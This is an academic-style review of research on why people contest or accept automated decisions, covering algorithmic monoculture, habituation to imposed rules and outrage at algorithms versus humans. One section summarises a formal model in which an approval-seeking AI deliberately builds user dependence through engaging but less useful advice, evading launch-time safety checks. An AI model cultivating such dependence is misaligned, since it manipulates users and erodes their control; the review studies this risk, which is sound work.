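Hirschman's idea of exit assumes that the next firm will treat a customer differently, which may not be true if all the firms use the same software. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2021) use the title phrase for automated systems that make uniform judgements across much of a sector. Computer scientists call this uniformity algorithmic monoculture, after the practice of planting a single crop. Creel and Hellman argue that arbitrary decisions, though not normally a moral problem in themselves, become one when many institutions use the same algorithm, or different algorithms based on the same data, because the institutions may then all exclude the same person for no good reason.

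Suppose 10,000 creditworthy people each apply to five banks, and every bank wrongly refuses 20% of them. If the banks make their mistakes independently, all five will refuse about three people (10,000 × 0.2⁵). If the banks share one model, they will all refuse the same 2,000 people. Each bank makes 2,000 wrong refusals in both cases, so an auditor who checked each bank separately would find no difference. Tests that compare error rates between groups can also miss the difference, because those rates can be equal even when every bank misjudges the same individuals.

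When banks decide independently, most people who are wrongly refused can apply elsewhere instead of appealing, so few appeals would be no cause for concern. If the banks share a model, an appeal may be the only remedy. It is also more valuable, because one correction could give the applicant access to all five banks. Hirschman would therefore expect the 2,000 people to speak up, and their shared complaint gives them good reason to organise.

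When several banks use the same model, applicants have a stronger reason to contest its decisions, but that reason is harder to see and they might not act on it. Each bank can blame the company that supplied the model, which has no dealings with applicants. Someone refused by five banks will also probably take the refusals for five separate opinions and conclude that the fault is their own. Felstiner and colleagues linked that kind of self-blame to silence. If self-blame is what keeps applicants quiet, telling them that all five refusals came from one model should lead to more appeals.

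### Advice that people stop questioning

Krook (2025) argues in *When Autonomy Breaks* that even an AI that acted in everyone's interest could leave people less able to run their own lives. If a system reliably makes better choices about jobs, partners and votes, anyone who overrules it can expect a worse result. People will therefore hand over more and more decisions, and in time they will lose the skill to make them. Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian decides for an adult who cannot manage their own affairs. In Krook's account, people lose the will to decide before they lose the ability, whereas Sahoo's account starts with the loss of ability.

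A formal model in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) shows how someone could come to depend on an AI one piece of advice at a time, without any change in what they want. The AI in the model can only talk, and the user is always free to ignore it. Oberman gives the everyday example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so she stops checking them, and a year later she can't find the way alone.

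The model tracks two things, the user's situation and a number *ε* between 0 and 1 for how much the user relies on the advice. In each round the user does what the advice says with probability *ε*, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to the rule

*ε*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − *δ*)*ε*ₜ + *η*(1 − *ε*ₜ),

where *η* is how strongly the latest message builds dependence and *δ* is how fast reliance fades. If *η* is 0.1 and nothing fades, reliance goes from 0 to 0.10, then to 0.19 and 0.271. Each step is smaller than the last because there is less independence left to lose.

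Oberman assumes that the system earns a reward equal to the user's approval. It can give a plain answer, which builds no reliance, or a more engaging and slightly less useful one, which does. The engaging answer costs *c* in approval now. But users who rely on the system rate the same answers more highly, by *α* for each unit of reliance, and this bonus continues in every later round. When reliance doesn't fade, building more of it pays if

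*αη*(1 − *ε*) × *γ*/(1 − *γ*) > *c*,

where *γ* is how much the system values the next round compared with the present one. A patient system has *γ* close to 1. With *α* = 1 and *c* = *η* = 0.1, Oberman's formulas give these results for a user who starts with no reliance:

| Patience (*γ*) | Rounds spent building reliance | Final reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.90 | 21 | 0.89 |

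Oberman's main result is that a safety check at launch cannot limit the loss of control. The user may ignore the system completely at launch, but reliance then grows. No message can shift the user's behaviour by more than the current level of reliance, so every message passes a test based on that limit, even as the limit rises. Oberman proves that no guarantee can rule out a nearly total loss of control if it depends only on the user's starting level of reliance and not on how far ahead the system plans.

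Two other safeguards work better. A fixed cap on reliance limits how much more control the user can lose, but does not undo earlier harm. Regularly wiping the system's influence can remove the incentive to build reliance. In an example with a slower build-up (*η* = 0.01) and *γ* = 0.95, the system does best by giving only plain answers if sessions last 15 rounds, but by building reliance if they last 16.

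Oberman also considers a benevolent system that always recommends what the user would have done anyway, so the user gets the same results as before. But in Oberman's simple example, a user with a reliance of 0.89 could guarantee themselves only 11% of the value of those results if the system turned against them. The example quantifies Pettit's point about Nora and her indulgent husband.

The model assumes that use deepens reliance, so it cannot be evidence that this happens. Testing that requires experiments on whether people overrule algorithms. The user in the model never notices the flattery or decides to check more often. The model also keeps skills and desires fixed, so it does not cover the losses that Krook describes.

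The model is also only indirectly relevant to contesting, because it applies to help that people request, such as driving directions, and people don't request decisions like suspensions. It fits an official who approves a program's recommendations better than it fits the person affected by them. If the official stops checking, there is one fewer person who might catch a mistake, even if the people affected are as willing to object as before.

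### Could people take the decisions back?

People who delegate a decision can often take it back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that handing decisions to AI is therefore not enough to show a permanent loss of control. People may keep the right to decide, alternatives to the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement, and anyone who predicts permanent disempowerment has to explain how all of these would fail. The fact that people have not regained control by a particular date does not prove that the loss is permanent either.

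This objection counts heavily against Sahoo, whose equation makes recovery impossible by leaving it out. It also applies to Kulveit and colleagues, who say that the loss of influence could be effectively irreversible. They argue that economic power can buy political power and cultural influence, which in turn protect economic power. This is a good reason to expect recovery to be difficult, but people in Gaventa's valley did organise again after decades of defeat.

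Sienicki and Sienicki, however, ask whether an organisation could reverse the delegation in practice, not just whether it has a formal right to withdraw. It may have the legal authority to switch off a system, and physical access to it, but be unable to do so because it has no other way to keep an essential service running. A benefits agency could test this by working without its software for a week. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who knew the rules, claimants would go unpaid, and the agency could do little with its right to return to human decisions. Backup systems, rehearsed procedures for switching over, and staff who keep their skills would all make that right easier to use.

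They also take seriously the objection that institutions will adapt. Aviation, nuclear energy and medicine all developed standards and regulators to manage their hazards, so institutions can learn, but they may not learn fast enough with AI.

Another objection is that AI helps people resist. It can explain a regulation, search public records and find other people with the same complaint. Patients already use it to write insurance appeals, and software could now do much of the land research that Gaventa's activists did themselves. The effect on individual appeals could be large. If AI cut the cost of an appeal from €60 to €5, the driver who stood to regain €400 would need a 1.25% chance of success to make appealing worthwhile, instead of 15%.

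This helps most with the loss of ability, because it makes up for missing skills and time. It does little for workers whose strike no longer costs their employer much. Operators can also use these tools. An agency that receives ten times as many appeals may have software reject nearly all of them, and if the driver's chance of winning falls to 1%, even a €5 appeal is not worth writing. Cheaper appeals therefore help only if someone with the power to change the decision still considers them properly.

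## Experiments and field studies on getting used to imposed rules

Lukes and Elster disagreed about whether rulers can shape what people want, but both accepted that people sometimes adjust their desires to what they can get. Researchers have studied this adjustment mostly through rules that governments impose on everybody, such as smoking bans, speed limits and internet censorship. They have repeatedly found that people object less to a rule once it is in force or looks certain. But few of these studies involve an algorithm, and most measure opinions rather than behavior.

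### Anger before and after a rule begins

People often want to resist when someone threatens or removes a freedom. Psychologists call this motivation reactance. Granulo, Fuchs and Böhm (2025) argue in *Psychological reactance to system-level policies before and after their implementation* that reactance to a new public rule is largely temporary. People are angriest while the rule is still a plan, and they calm down after it takes effect.

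Granulo and colleagues' first study used a European survey from 2005 and 2006, in which 49,674 people in 26 countries rated their opposition to smoking bans on a scale of one to four. Belgium, Scotland and Spain introduced bans in indoor workplaces between the two rounds. Average opposition fell by 6% in Belgium and 17% in Scotland, but did not fall significantly in Spain, according to Faunalytics' *Getting Past The Growing Pains Of Systemic Policy Change*. The researchers suspect that the argument continued in Spain because its ban was partial and more permissive. This is plausible, but it is an after-the-fact explanation for one case out of three. They also found less resistance after the introduction of seatbelt laws in the United States and stricter speed limits in the Netherlands, according to the Technical University of Munich's *Why people reject new rules* (2025).

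With real bans, it is hard to separate adaptation from learning. A smoker who feared that the local pub would close could see a year later that it was still open. If that changed his mind, he had a good reason to stop objecting, and his silence afterwards reflects satisfaction.

Six preregistered experiments, with 4,629 participants in total, avoid this problem by using imaginary rules. Half the participants read that a rule would begin in a year, while the other half read that the same rule had begun a year earlier. All then rated their anger at the government from one to six.

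| Participants | Rule | What else the researchers asked or varied |
|---|---|---|
| 719 in the UK | 30% tax increase | Whether the tax fell on cars, alcohol or meat |
| 244 in the UK | Compulsory vaccination | General support for vaccination |
| 809 in Germany | Motorway speed limit | General support for speed limits |
| 600 in the UK | Ban on commuting by car | Attention to personal losses and social gains |
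| 1,635 in the UK | Ban on commuting by car | Half wrote about what they would lose |
| 622 in the UK | Ban on commuting by car | Half read about the intended benefits |

Overall, resistance was 16% lower to existing rules than to planned ones. That would bring an anger rating of 4.0 down to about 3.4, so many people who were angry about the plan would still be fairly angry about the rule. The difference was larger for taxes on cars and alcohol than for a tax on meat, and larger for vaccination than for speed limits. People's earlier opinions of vaccines or speed limits did not explain the difference.

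Granulo and colleagues attribute the difference to attention. Before a change, people think about what they personally will lose, and afterward they think more about what society gains. The experiments on the car ban support this. Participants who read about a future ban focused more on their own losses. Those who had to write about such losses became more resistant, while those who read that the ban would improve health and safety and cut emissions became less resistant. Reynolds (2025), in *Unpopular policies get an easier ride once passed*, points out that the research did not account for general trust in government.

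A more basic limitation is that nobody in the experiments lived under the rule for a year. Participants reacted to the idea of an established rule, and they may have reasoned that a ban that had lasted a year probably worked. They could have drawn that conclusion without getting used to the ban.

The attention theory also implies that drivers might come to accept that a platform rates them and still be furious whenever a rating costs them a week's pay. A smoking ban takes something away once, but a system that suspends drivers causes a new loss with each suspension.

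Resistance can also continue after a rule is introduced or shift to other behavior. *Reactions to policy action* describes how backlash against costly climate policies can threaten their survival as well as their adoption. In surveys and experiments in Germany and the United States, *Vaccination policy reactance* (Sprengholz, Felgendreff and colleagues, 2021) found that anger about compulsory COVID-19 vaccination could reduce people's willingness to get a flu vaccine or follow other protective measures, an effect that a count of formal objections to the mandate would miss.

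### Certain rules and uncertain ones

Earlier research had produced two well-supported but contradictory accounts of how people respond to losing a freedom. They either value it more (reactance) or talk themselves into liking the new situation (rationalization). In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) proposed that the response depends on whether the restriction is certain.

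In their first study, 76 students read that lower speed limits in cities would improve safety. One group read nothing else. A second group read that the government had decided to lower the limits and that the law would definitely take effect. A third read that it would take effect if a majority of officials voted for it, which they probably would. Students who thought the law was certain liked lower limits more than the first group did, and those who thought it was only likely liked them less.

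Both effects came from the students who drove often, with standardized coefficients of 0.41 for the certain law and −0.40 for the uncertain one. Students who rarely drove showed neither reaction. This suggests that people rationalize a restriction because it affects them, and may do so more when they have more to lose.

To test whether the students had simply assumed that a law without opponents must be good, Laurin and colleagues told 258 Americans about a plan to ban phone use while driving, either in the United States or in India. Americans who expected a ban at home to be certain said that using a phone while driving mattered less to them. Those who thought the ban was likely but not certain said it mattered more, and they reacted about equally whether the chance of rejection was "quite small" or "reasonable". The Indian plan did not change people's opinions, as it should have if they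 were only judging the law's merits.

That last result may bear on appeals. If a slim chance of escape is enough to keep people objecting, an appeals office that seldom helps anyone might sustain resentment rather than calm people down, as Sahoo feared. But this is a guess, because participants were thinking about whether a law would take effect, not about seeking an exception to one already in force. A slim chance may also keep a driver angry without making an appeal worth her time.

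The evidence for this pattern is also limited. The first study had about 25 people in each group and the second about 32. In the first, the overall comparisons with the control group gave *p*-values of 0.04 and 0.06, on either side of the usual 0.05 threshold. Laurin and colleagues also doubt that people would rationalize every rule that is certain to take effect. Their example is a government suddenly announcing that the state will arrange all marriages.

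They speculated that their findings might help explain the uprisings in the Middle East at the time, because people rationalize a regime that seems permanent but become angry when they learn that others have toppled a similar one. If so, news of a victory could revive opposition among people who had come to approve of a system, as well as among those who had only given up. To distinguish the two groups, a researcher would have to ask people, before the news arrived, what they thought of the system.

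Laurin (2018), in *Inaugurating Rationalization*, later looked for rationalization outside the laboratory by surveying people just before and just after three changes that everyone knew were coming. Pacific Standard's *How the Intolerable Becomes Acceptable* reports the sample sizes. When San Francisco banned plastic water bottles, 29 residents answered the day before the ban and 50 others answered in the following week. The later group viewed the ban more favourably. In Ontario, 127 smokers answered two days before a ban on smoking in parks and on restaurant patios, and 121 answered two days after it began.

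The Ontario smokers had already told Laurin how often they smoked in those places. Those asked again before the ban gave about the same answer, but those asked after it began remembered smoking there less than they had originally reported, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Dreading Congestion Pricing?*. Remembering less smoking would make the ban seem like a smaller loss. The change in their recollections is better evidence of rationalization than a rise in approval would be, because two days of experience with a ban could not change how much a person had smoked before it.

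The third study followed 621 Americans through Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2017. In the three days after it, nearly twice as many had become more positive about Trump as had become more negative. The shift also appeared among people who said they had learned nothing new about him and who disliked the inauguration performance.

These changes happened within days, too fast for people to have gradually got used to anything. They look like a one-time adjustment when a situation becomes real, so they give no reason to expect a person to object less to a fifth adverse decision than to a second. Average opinion can also become slightly more favorable while the most determined opponents still protest. Millions of Americans joined the Women's March the day after the inauguration, while Laurin's last survey was under way.

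The 2012 study and the work of Granulo and colleagues seem to conflict, because participants in the later experiments were angrier about a planned rule than about an existing one, even though the plan had a date. But the planned rule was a year away, so participants may have thought the government could still drop it. Laurin's field studies also suggest that people rationalize an expected change somewhat before it arrives and more once it does. The attention and rationalization accounts both predict less anger after a rule begins. The anger should return when people think about their losses again if attention is the cause, or when the rule looks reversible if rationalization is.

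### Accepting an outcome

Munz, Greenberg and Morwitz (2025) ran seven experiments with 2,557 participants that give a clearer idea of when rationalization fails. They argue in *Bounded rationalization* that acceptance matters more than choice in leading people to play down an option's faults. Psychologists had long thought that people did this because they had chosen the option. Acceptance here means the feeling that an outcome is settled, whether or not the person likes it.

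In one experiment, participants rated the features of several hotels and learned two weeks later that their employer had booked one of the hotels. They came to prefer the assigned hotel, mainly by deciding that its drawbacks were unimportant. Costa's *When Acceptance Kicks In, We Start Liking What We Get* reports similar results when a computer or a coin toss assigned people boring transcription work. So people can rationalize an outcome a machine picked for them, at least when the stakes are low and they accept the procedure.

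Munz and colleagues identify finality and consent to the procedure as factors that increase acceptance. Their result on finality agrees with a different research team's earlier finding about laws that were certain to take effect. Their result on consent suggests that finality is not always enough. In one experiment, participants expected to choose a free gift, but the researchers refused to let them choose, and the participants did not rationalize the gift they got. People who think somebody has cheated them may not come to like the result, even when they know they can't change it.

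An automated suspension can be final without seeming legitimate. A driver who agreed to a rating system and understands it may persuade himself to accept a low score. A driver who loses his account because of a fraud signal that nobody will explain has consented to much less, and on this evidence he is more likely to stay angry.

### Censorship that looks ordinary

China's internet censorship is closer to many automated systems, because it combines software filters with human decisions and affects people repeatedly. Yang (2024) argues in *Essays on Censorship and Public Opinion in Authoritarian Regimes* that much of the public sees it as a normal part of running the internet. The political scientist Tony Zirui Yang published the main study in the *Journal of Politics* in 2025. Most of the 28 million censored articles in its dataset were unrelated to politically threatening subjects, according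 to Poliscidata's *Censoring the Small Stuff*.

Yang then ran two survey experiments in China. Some respondents saw examples of censored political content, and others saw a mix of political and non-political examples. The second group expressed more support for censorship and for the regime. Yang argues that removing trivial material makes censorship as a whole look less like repression.

Respondents may also have answered more cautiously. Censors who delete harmless posts as well as criticism might seem more thorough, and a critical survey answer might then seem more dangerous. Random assignment can't rule this out, because the examples themselves could have changed how safe people felt. Scott would at least want to know what respondents told their friends afterwards.

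Support also depends on what people think the censors remove. Wang and Mark (2015), in *Internet Censorship in China*, cite a 2007 survey in which 87% of respondents supported controls on pornography but only 27% supported censoring online chats. Similarly, if most of what a platform deletes is spam and fraud, users may see the deletion of a legitimate post as part of the same useful service. Yang did not, however, test platforms acting on their own initiative.

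People may approve more of a system when they help to run it. In another of Yang's studies, more than half the respondents had reported online content to the authorities or platforms, and those whom Yang encouraged to report simulated posts then supported the censorship apparatus more, as Poliscidata notes. Passengers who rate drivers also help to run a system, and they might become more comfortable with suspensions based on their ratings. That would be little evidence of how the drivers who lose their accounts respond.

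Wang and Mark surveyed Chinese internet users and concluded that people come to see censorship as more normal over time. They asked only people who knew about the censorship for their attitudes to it. This was a sensible precaution because people who don't know about a restriction haven't got used to it, and in an earlier survey 89% of Chinese users had said they could see everything on the internet.

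More information does not always make control seem more normal. In a survey experiment and 50 interviews in China, *Knowing Is Disturbing* found that revealing details about digital surveillance and censorship slightly increased negative emotions and greatly reduced positive ones. Yang's respondents became more supportive after learning about censorship, probably because they learned how much ordinary material censors remove, while those in *Knowing Is Disturbing* learned how intrusive digital control is.

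### Reviving a demand that had faded

In *The Impact of Media Censorship*, Yuyu Chen and David Yang (2019) tested whether a lack of interest in uncensored news is permanent or persists only because people have never tried it. They studied 1,800 university students in Beijing. Some received free tools for getting round the censorship for 18 months, and some of these also received small incentives to visit blocked Western news sites over four months. A comparison group received neither and used the internet as usual.

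Free access alone had little effect. Nearly half the students never used the tools, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked news sites. An observer might have concluded that the students were satisfied with the news they had or too frightened to look elsewhere.

The incentives increased students' interest in foreign news. After the payments stopped, the encouraged students still spent 435% more time on foreign news sites and trusted them more than before. By the end, about 23% of the newly exposed students paid for access with their own money. Chen and Yang doubt that fear explains the earlier lack of interest, because modest incentives would probably not have overcome it. They think students had underestimated how much they would value uncensored news.

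The students also became more sceptical of the government and more willing to say they would act to bring about change. They were 42.4% more likely to know about protests in Hong Kong, according to Stanford SCCEI's *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*. On a combined measure of knowledge, attitudes and intentions, access and encouragement moved the median student from the 47th percentile to the 55th.

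La Boétie thought that people who had never seen the sun would not miss it. The Beijing students did not miss uncensored internet access at first, but four months were enough for some of them to start paying for it. So habit can keep people from using a freedom that costs them nothing, and a little practice can weaken the habit. The same might be true of appeals. If people don't appeal because they have never tried it, help with a first appeal could lead them to file a second on their own. If they have tried and lost, the same help may have no effect.

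However, reading is safer than protesting, and the new knowledge did not spread far. When one student followed foreign news and knew about a sensitive event, her roommate was 12.7 percentage points more likely to answer a question about it correctly. Chen and Yang calculated that this effect was too small to inform the whole student population, even if many more students had free access. If every student also received the encouragement, enough would seek out the news for the rest to hear it.

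### Living with cameras and sensors

*Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home* (Oulasvirta, Pihlajamaa and colleagues, 2012) comes closest to measuring habituation directly. With the residents' consent, the researchers installed video cameras with microphones in ten Finnish households and logged the use of computers, phones, televisions and store cards. The twelve participants filled in questionnaires every month and gave interviews after six and twelve months. All but one found the surveillance annoying, worrying or worse.

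The distress levelled off after about three months, according to Aalto University's *Study exposes the negative effects of increasing computerized surveillance* (2012). The researchers thought the main reason was that people had changed how they lived, rather than that they had got used to being watched. Almost all the participants altered their behaviour to control what the equipment recorded. Some hid activities from the sensors, and others moved them out of the house. One household found the loss of privacy unbearable and left the study after six months.

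So the questionnaires partly measured how well people had learned to avoid the cameras. Oulasvirta added that these arrangements were fragile because an unexpected social event could disrupt them. If the participants had really stopped minding the cameras, a surprise visitor should not have mattered much.

Roques, Vidal and colleagues (2025) studied four pairs of French students who lived in turn, each pair for an academic year, in a flat with more than 70 sensors. The students took steps to protect their data at first but later gave them up, which Roques and colleagues attribute to habituation. The Finnish participants, by contrast, kept avoiding the equipment while their distress levelled off.

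Both studies are very small, and the Finnish households had volunteered through an internet advertisement. Neither strictly tested habituation, which would require removing the sensors for a few months, then putting them back to see whether the first reaction returned. The French students may have stopped protecting their data because it was tiring, or because nothing bad had happened. The second is a good reason to relax about a sensor, but it does not apply to a driver who has just lost his income.

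### From public rules to automated decisions

Finality probably matters for automated decisions too. People rationalized speed limits, water-bottle bans and hotel bookings, so there is little reason to think software is an exception. But governments had announced and explained most of the rules in these studies, and many of the rules were arguably good for the public. Someone who approves of a smoking ban after a year may be right about its benefits. An applicant refused credit without explanation has no public benefit to consider and no evidence that others bear the same burden.

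Milder attitudes also do not necessarily lead to fewer challenges. Suppose 100 people receive a decision they dislike and the ten angriest appeal. If only the other 90 calm down, average anger falls but there are still ten appeals. If the ten calm down too, appeals could disappear with only a small further change in the average. A 16% difference in resistance is compatible with either result, and Granulo and colleagues did not give their participants a decision to appeal. Among the studies of attitudes and information, Chen and Yang came closest to measuring action, by recording what students read and whether they paid for access.

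None of these researchers varied how many organisations set the rules, so it is only an inference that people who rationalize inescapable rules will also rationalize concentrated control. It is somewhat plausible because people who have nowhere else to go may see a decision as more final. But they may also see a dominant company's power as illegitimate, which seems to prevent rationalization, or think that a court or regulator could still overrule the company, which seems to encourage reactance. News such as the Dutch fine against Uber could make a company's rules look less permanent.

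Researchers could test the inference fairly cheaply by showing couriers the same rating rule and telling some of them that one delivery app in their city uses it, and others that every app does. They would ask both groups whether the rule is fair, then give each courier a real chance to object. If the couriers told that every app uses the rule think it fairer and object less often, concentrated control has probably made them more accepting. If they object less often but think it just as unfair, they are more likely to be resigned than accepting.

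## Experiments comparing anger at algorithms with anger at people

Smoking bans and speed limits are clearly made by people, but when software closes a driver's account, she may not know whom to be angry with. If automated decisions provoke less anger than human ones, people might contest them less even before getting used to them. Psychologists have tested this by describing the same bad decision to all participants and varying only whether a person or an algorithm made it.

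### Discrimination in hiring

Amazon once developed software that rated job applicants and marked down CVs with phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The company scrapped the software amid public outrage and said it had never been used. *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight experiments based on this case. In most of them, participants read about AeonTech, a fictional software company that received many applications from women but hired almost none. An audit had traced the disparity to the first round of screening, which gave women fewer stars than men. Half the participants read that a human resources specialist had awarded the stars, and the other half read that a self-learning algorithm had.

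In the main test, 770 Americans rated their anger, outrage and disgust at the discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 73 for the specialist and 61 for the algorithm, so people were still fairly outraged at the algorithm. The gap was 0.42 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call small to medium. Five further studies, covering race and age discrimination as well as gender, found gaps of 0.26 to 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap came from the largest sample, 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, so the true figure may be nearer the low end.

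The main test began with only 240 people, and the gap in that first sample was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.098). Bigman and colleagues then preregistered a larger sample and recruited more people. Adding participants after a nearly significant result makes a false positive more likely, but the final result was strong enough, and the other studies consistent enough, that the finding is probably not a false positive.

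The researchers attribute the gap in outrage to perceived motive. Participants were less inclined to think that the algorithm disliked women or did not want to hire them, and the gap disappeared once the researchers controlled for this. This correlation can't establish the cause, so in another experiment they changed the apparent motive. They told 783 people about discrimination at Amazon, gave some of them details about the firm that had written the software, and asked all of them to rate their outrage from one to seven.

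| Who rated the applicants | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| A human specialist | 5.85 |
| An algorithm from a firm known for hostility to women | 5.83 |
| An algorithm, with nothing about its programmers | 5.52 |
| An algorithm from a firm that women founded and run | 4.96 |

Outrage returned to the level for a human when participants learned that the programmers worked for a sexist firm. Bigman and colleagues acknowledge that participants may simply have been angry at the firm. In another experiment, with 737 people, they described the algorithm to some participants as a humanlike judge with its own tastes and to others as a tool. The humanlike algorithm seemed more prejudiced (60 out of 100, against 46 for the tool), but outrage was 52 for both. The researchers suggest that people are also more forgiving of machines that seem human. So motive matters, but making an algorithm seem more prejudiced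 does not always make people angrier.

Felstiner and colleagues held that people must find someone to blame before they make a claim. Given the result about the programmers, a journalist who shows who built a system and what they knew about its faults could give people someone to blame and restore much of the missing anger.

### Anger at the company

People usually complain to an organisation, so their anger at the company matters more for contesting than their anger at the discrimination. The evidence on anger at the company is less clear. In one experiment, Bigman and colleagues measured outrage at AeonTech before and after participants heard about discrimination. Beforehand, participants were angrier at the company if it used an algorithm rather than a human specialist to screen applicants (24 out of 100, against 11). Afterwards, the figures were 65 for the algorithm and 60 for the specialist,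 a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers emphasise that outrage rose less in the algorithm group, by 41 points rather than 49. But the decision to complain depends on a person's level of anger rather than the increase.

When another group judged two discriminating companies side by side, they were slightly harder on the one with the human specialist. In a sample of 155 Norwegian technology workers, people were a little less outraged by a biased algorithm than by a biased specialist, especially if they said they knew a lot about AI. Yet the algorithm and specialist groups did not differ significantly in whether they wanted the company to apologise, investigate itself and hire more women, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest difference.

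The largest practical difference was in judgments of legal liability. The researchers asked 225 men about a lawsuit in which rejected women accused the company of intentional discrimination. On average, the men rated the company's liability at 67 out of 100 when a specialist had screened the applicants and 49 when an algorithm had. If jurors think the same way, suing over an algorithm will be harder, and lawyers may turn such cases down. However, the participants had read that the women needed to prove intent, so some of them may have been applying the law. The experiment did not cover lawsuits over hiring practices that disproportionately exclude women, which American law allows regardless of the employer's intent.

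All these participants judged events that had happened to other people. In the British sample, men were clearly less outraged when an algorithm discriminated against women than when a person did. The gap among women was smaller and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). This finding was exploratory, but if it holds, members of the injured group may keep more of their anger. They would still need help from jurors, colleagues and voters, who might not share that anger.

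### Unfair treatment and later indifference

*AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024; published in *Cognition* in 2025) reports four experiments, with 2,425 people in total, in which the participants were the victims. The experiments used two games. In the first, an allocator divided money or tasks and gave the participant a much worse deal than somebody else. Half the participants learned that the allocator was an AI and half that it was a human. Participants could not refuse or appeal.

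In the second game, the participant decided how to divide a reward and could give up some of their own share to punish a different person, who had treated someone else unfairly. Economists call this prosocial punishment, because the punisher gives something up to uphold a standard that benefits others. Cian, Longoni and Kyung, three of the researchers, compare it to reporting a colleague's misconduct or boycotting a harmful company.

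| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair human | Punished after an unfair AI | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 18.7% | 11.7% | 7.0 |
| 2a | 401 | 87.7% | 77.8% | 9.9 |
| 2b | 521 | 84.4% | 74.2% | 10.2 |
| 3 | 1,004 | 77.4% | 64.0% | 13.4 |

Punishment was much more common in the later experiments than in the first, perhaps because they added a fair player who gained when the participant punished the unfair one. The effects are small by the usual standards, equivalent to correlations between 0.10 and 0.15. The last experiment is the most convincing because it had the most participants and their choices in the second game had real consequences. Its first game also involved time rather than money, so the effect carried over from one kind of unfairness to another.

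Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to blame. In experiments 2a and 2b, people blamed the AI less than the human for the unfair allocation, and those who assigned less blame had less desire to punish injustice in the second game. This fits what Bigman and colleagues found about motive. But Zhang and colleagues varied who made the allocation and measured blame afterwards, so something else about dealing with a machine could have reduced both blame and punishment. An experiment could test this by telling some participants that a named manager had instructed the AI to divide the money unfairly. If blame is the cause, those participants should punish about as often as people who received an unfair allocation from a human.

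The experiments also don't show that AI causes indifference, as the term "AI-induced indifference" implies. Each compared an unfair AI with an unfair human. Perhaps the AI made people indifferent, or perhaps the human made them vengeful and the AI had no effect. To tell which, researchers would need the punishment rate among people who had experienced neither.

Even so, the finding matters for collective resistance, which depends on people making an effort to oppose wrongs done to others. The 171 Uber drivers had an association to complain for them. Such associations may be harder to form if automated unfairness makes people slightly less willing to stand up for others. The experiments do not show whether participants would have contested the AI's own decision, because they had no opportunity to do so.

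### Distrust of algorithms

The best-known idea in this field is algorithm aversion, people's reluctance to use an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it outperforms humans. Most of that research concerns people who can choose whether to follow an algorithm's advice. People subject to automated decisions don't have that choice, so *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (Treyger, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) instead measured an "algorithmic penalty", meaning how much more harshly people judge a decision when an algorithm makes it.

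For this study, the research organisation RAND surveyed 5,000 people chosen to represent the US population. Each read about a well-qualified applicant who did not get a job, and then about an eligible worker whose claim for unemployment benefits was wrongly flagged as possible fraud and denied. The decision-maker in each case was randomly either a human or an AI. In the hiring case, 65% of those who read about an AI thought the process unfair, compared with 23% of those who read about human recruiters. In the benefits case, the figures were 70% for the AI and 41.5% for humans.

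Respondents also imagined themselves in each situation and answered questions about legal action. They were no less likely to say they would challenge an algorithm's decision than a human's, and if anything slightly more likely. Saying so in a survey takes no effort, but that is true for both kinds of decision, so the comparison is still informative. It doesn't support the idea that people give up as soon as they learn that software made the decision.

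### Blaming and punishing

If people blame an algorithm less, they may blame the humans behind it more. In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) tested this in three studies with 1,153 participants. In the first, a company's AI rejected a job applicant called Taylor. Some participants read that the AI gave no reason, others that it rejected Taylor because she lacked experience, and others that it rejected her because she was a woman. The last explanation increased blame for the developer and the company, but not for the AI.

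In the second study, a hospital's AI decided that a woman with symptoms of a heart attack was not a critical case. In one version a doctor saw her eight hours later and prescribed medication, and in the other she died. Her death increased blame for the hospital more than for the developer or the AI. Some participants thought that a machine could deserve blame, and they blamed the AI about as much as they blamed the humans. Others saw no point in blaming it.

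This finding is fairly encouraging for people who want to contest decisions, because a hospital can pay compensation or change its procedures. It does not contradict the work on outrage, since Lima and colleagues did not test a version in which a human made the same decision. But companies might be able to redirect the blame. According to Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds*, a summary of research from Sookmyung Women's University in South Korea, people who see an AI as humanlike blame it more and blame the people responsible for it less. An employer that gives its screening software a name and a friendly voice might therefore receive fewer complaints about its own conduct.

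Some people want to punish the machine itself. In *Till I can get my satisfaction*, Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) reviewed the literature on this desire and found very little research. In earlier studies by Lima and others, participants said they wanted to punish AI systems that had caused harm. But they did not expect punishment to work as retribution or deterrence, and most were unwilling to grant an AI the assets or independence that would give it something to lose. In an older experiment, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the amount received by a computer that had cheated them, although they later recognised that money means nothing to a computer.

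Ungless and colleagues worry about a "satisfaction gap", in which the courts punish a developer but victims still feel that the real culprit has escaped. A related risk is that people won't bother to make a claim if there is no one they would be satisfied to see punished. This hasn't yet been shown, and a driver who gets her account back may not care whether the software is punished.

People can also direct their anger about AI at others with little power. In *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), 491 participants could spend their own money to reduce the earnings of other participants, who had completed a task with or without a language model. On average, they destroyed 36% of the earnings of those who had relied on the model entirely. Hostility to AI can therefore be strong enough that people pay to express it. At work, such anger might divide employees rather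 than unite them against the company that sets the rules.

A manager who follows a program's recommendation probably doesn't escape punishment either. In *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior*, evaluators held selfish people more responsible if they had followed an AI's advice than if they had followed a human's, but punished both groups equally. People formally approve many automated decisions, and this result suggests they remain possible targets for complaints.

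### How distrust and weak outrage fit together

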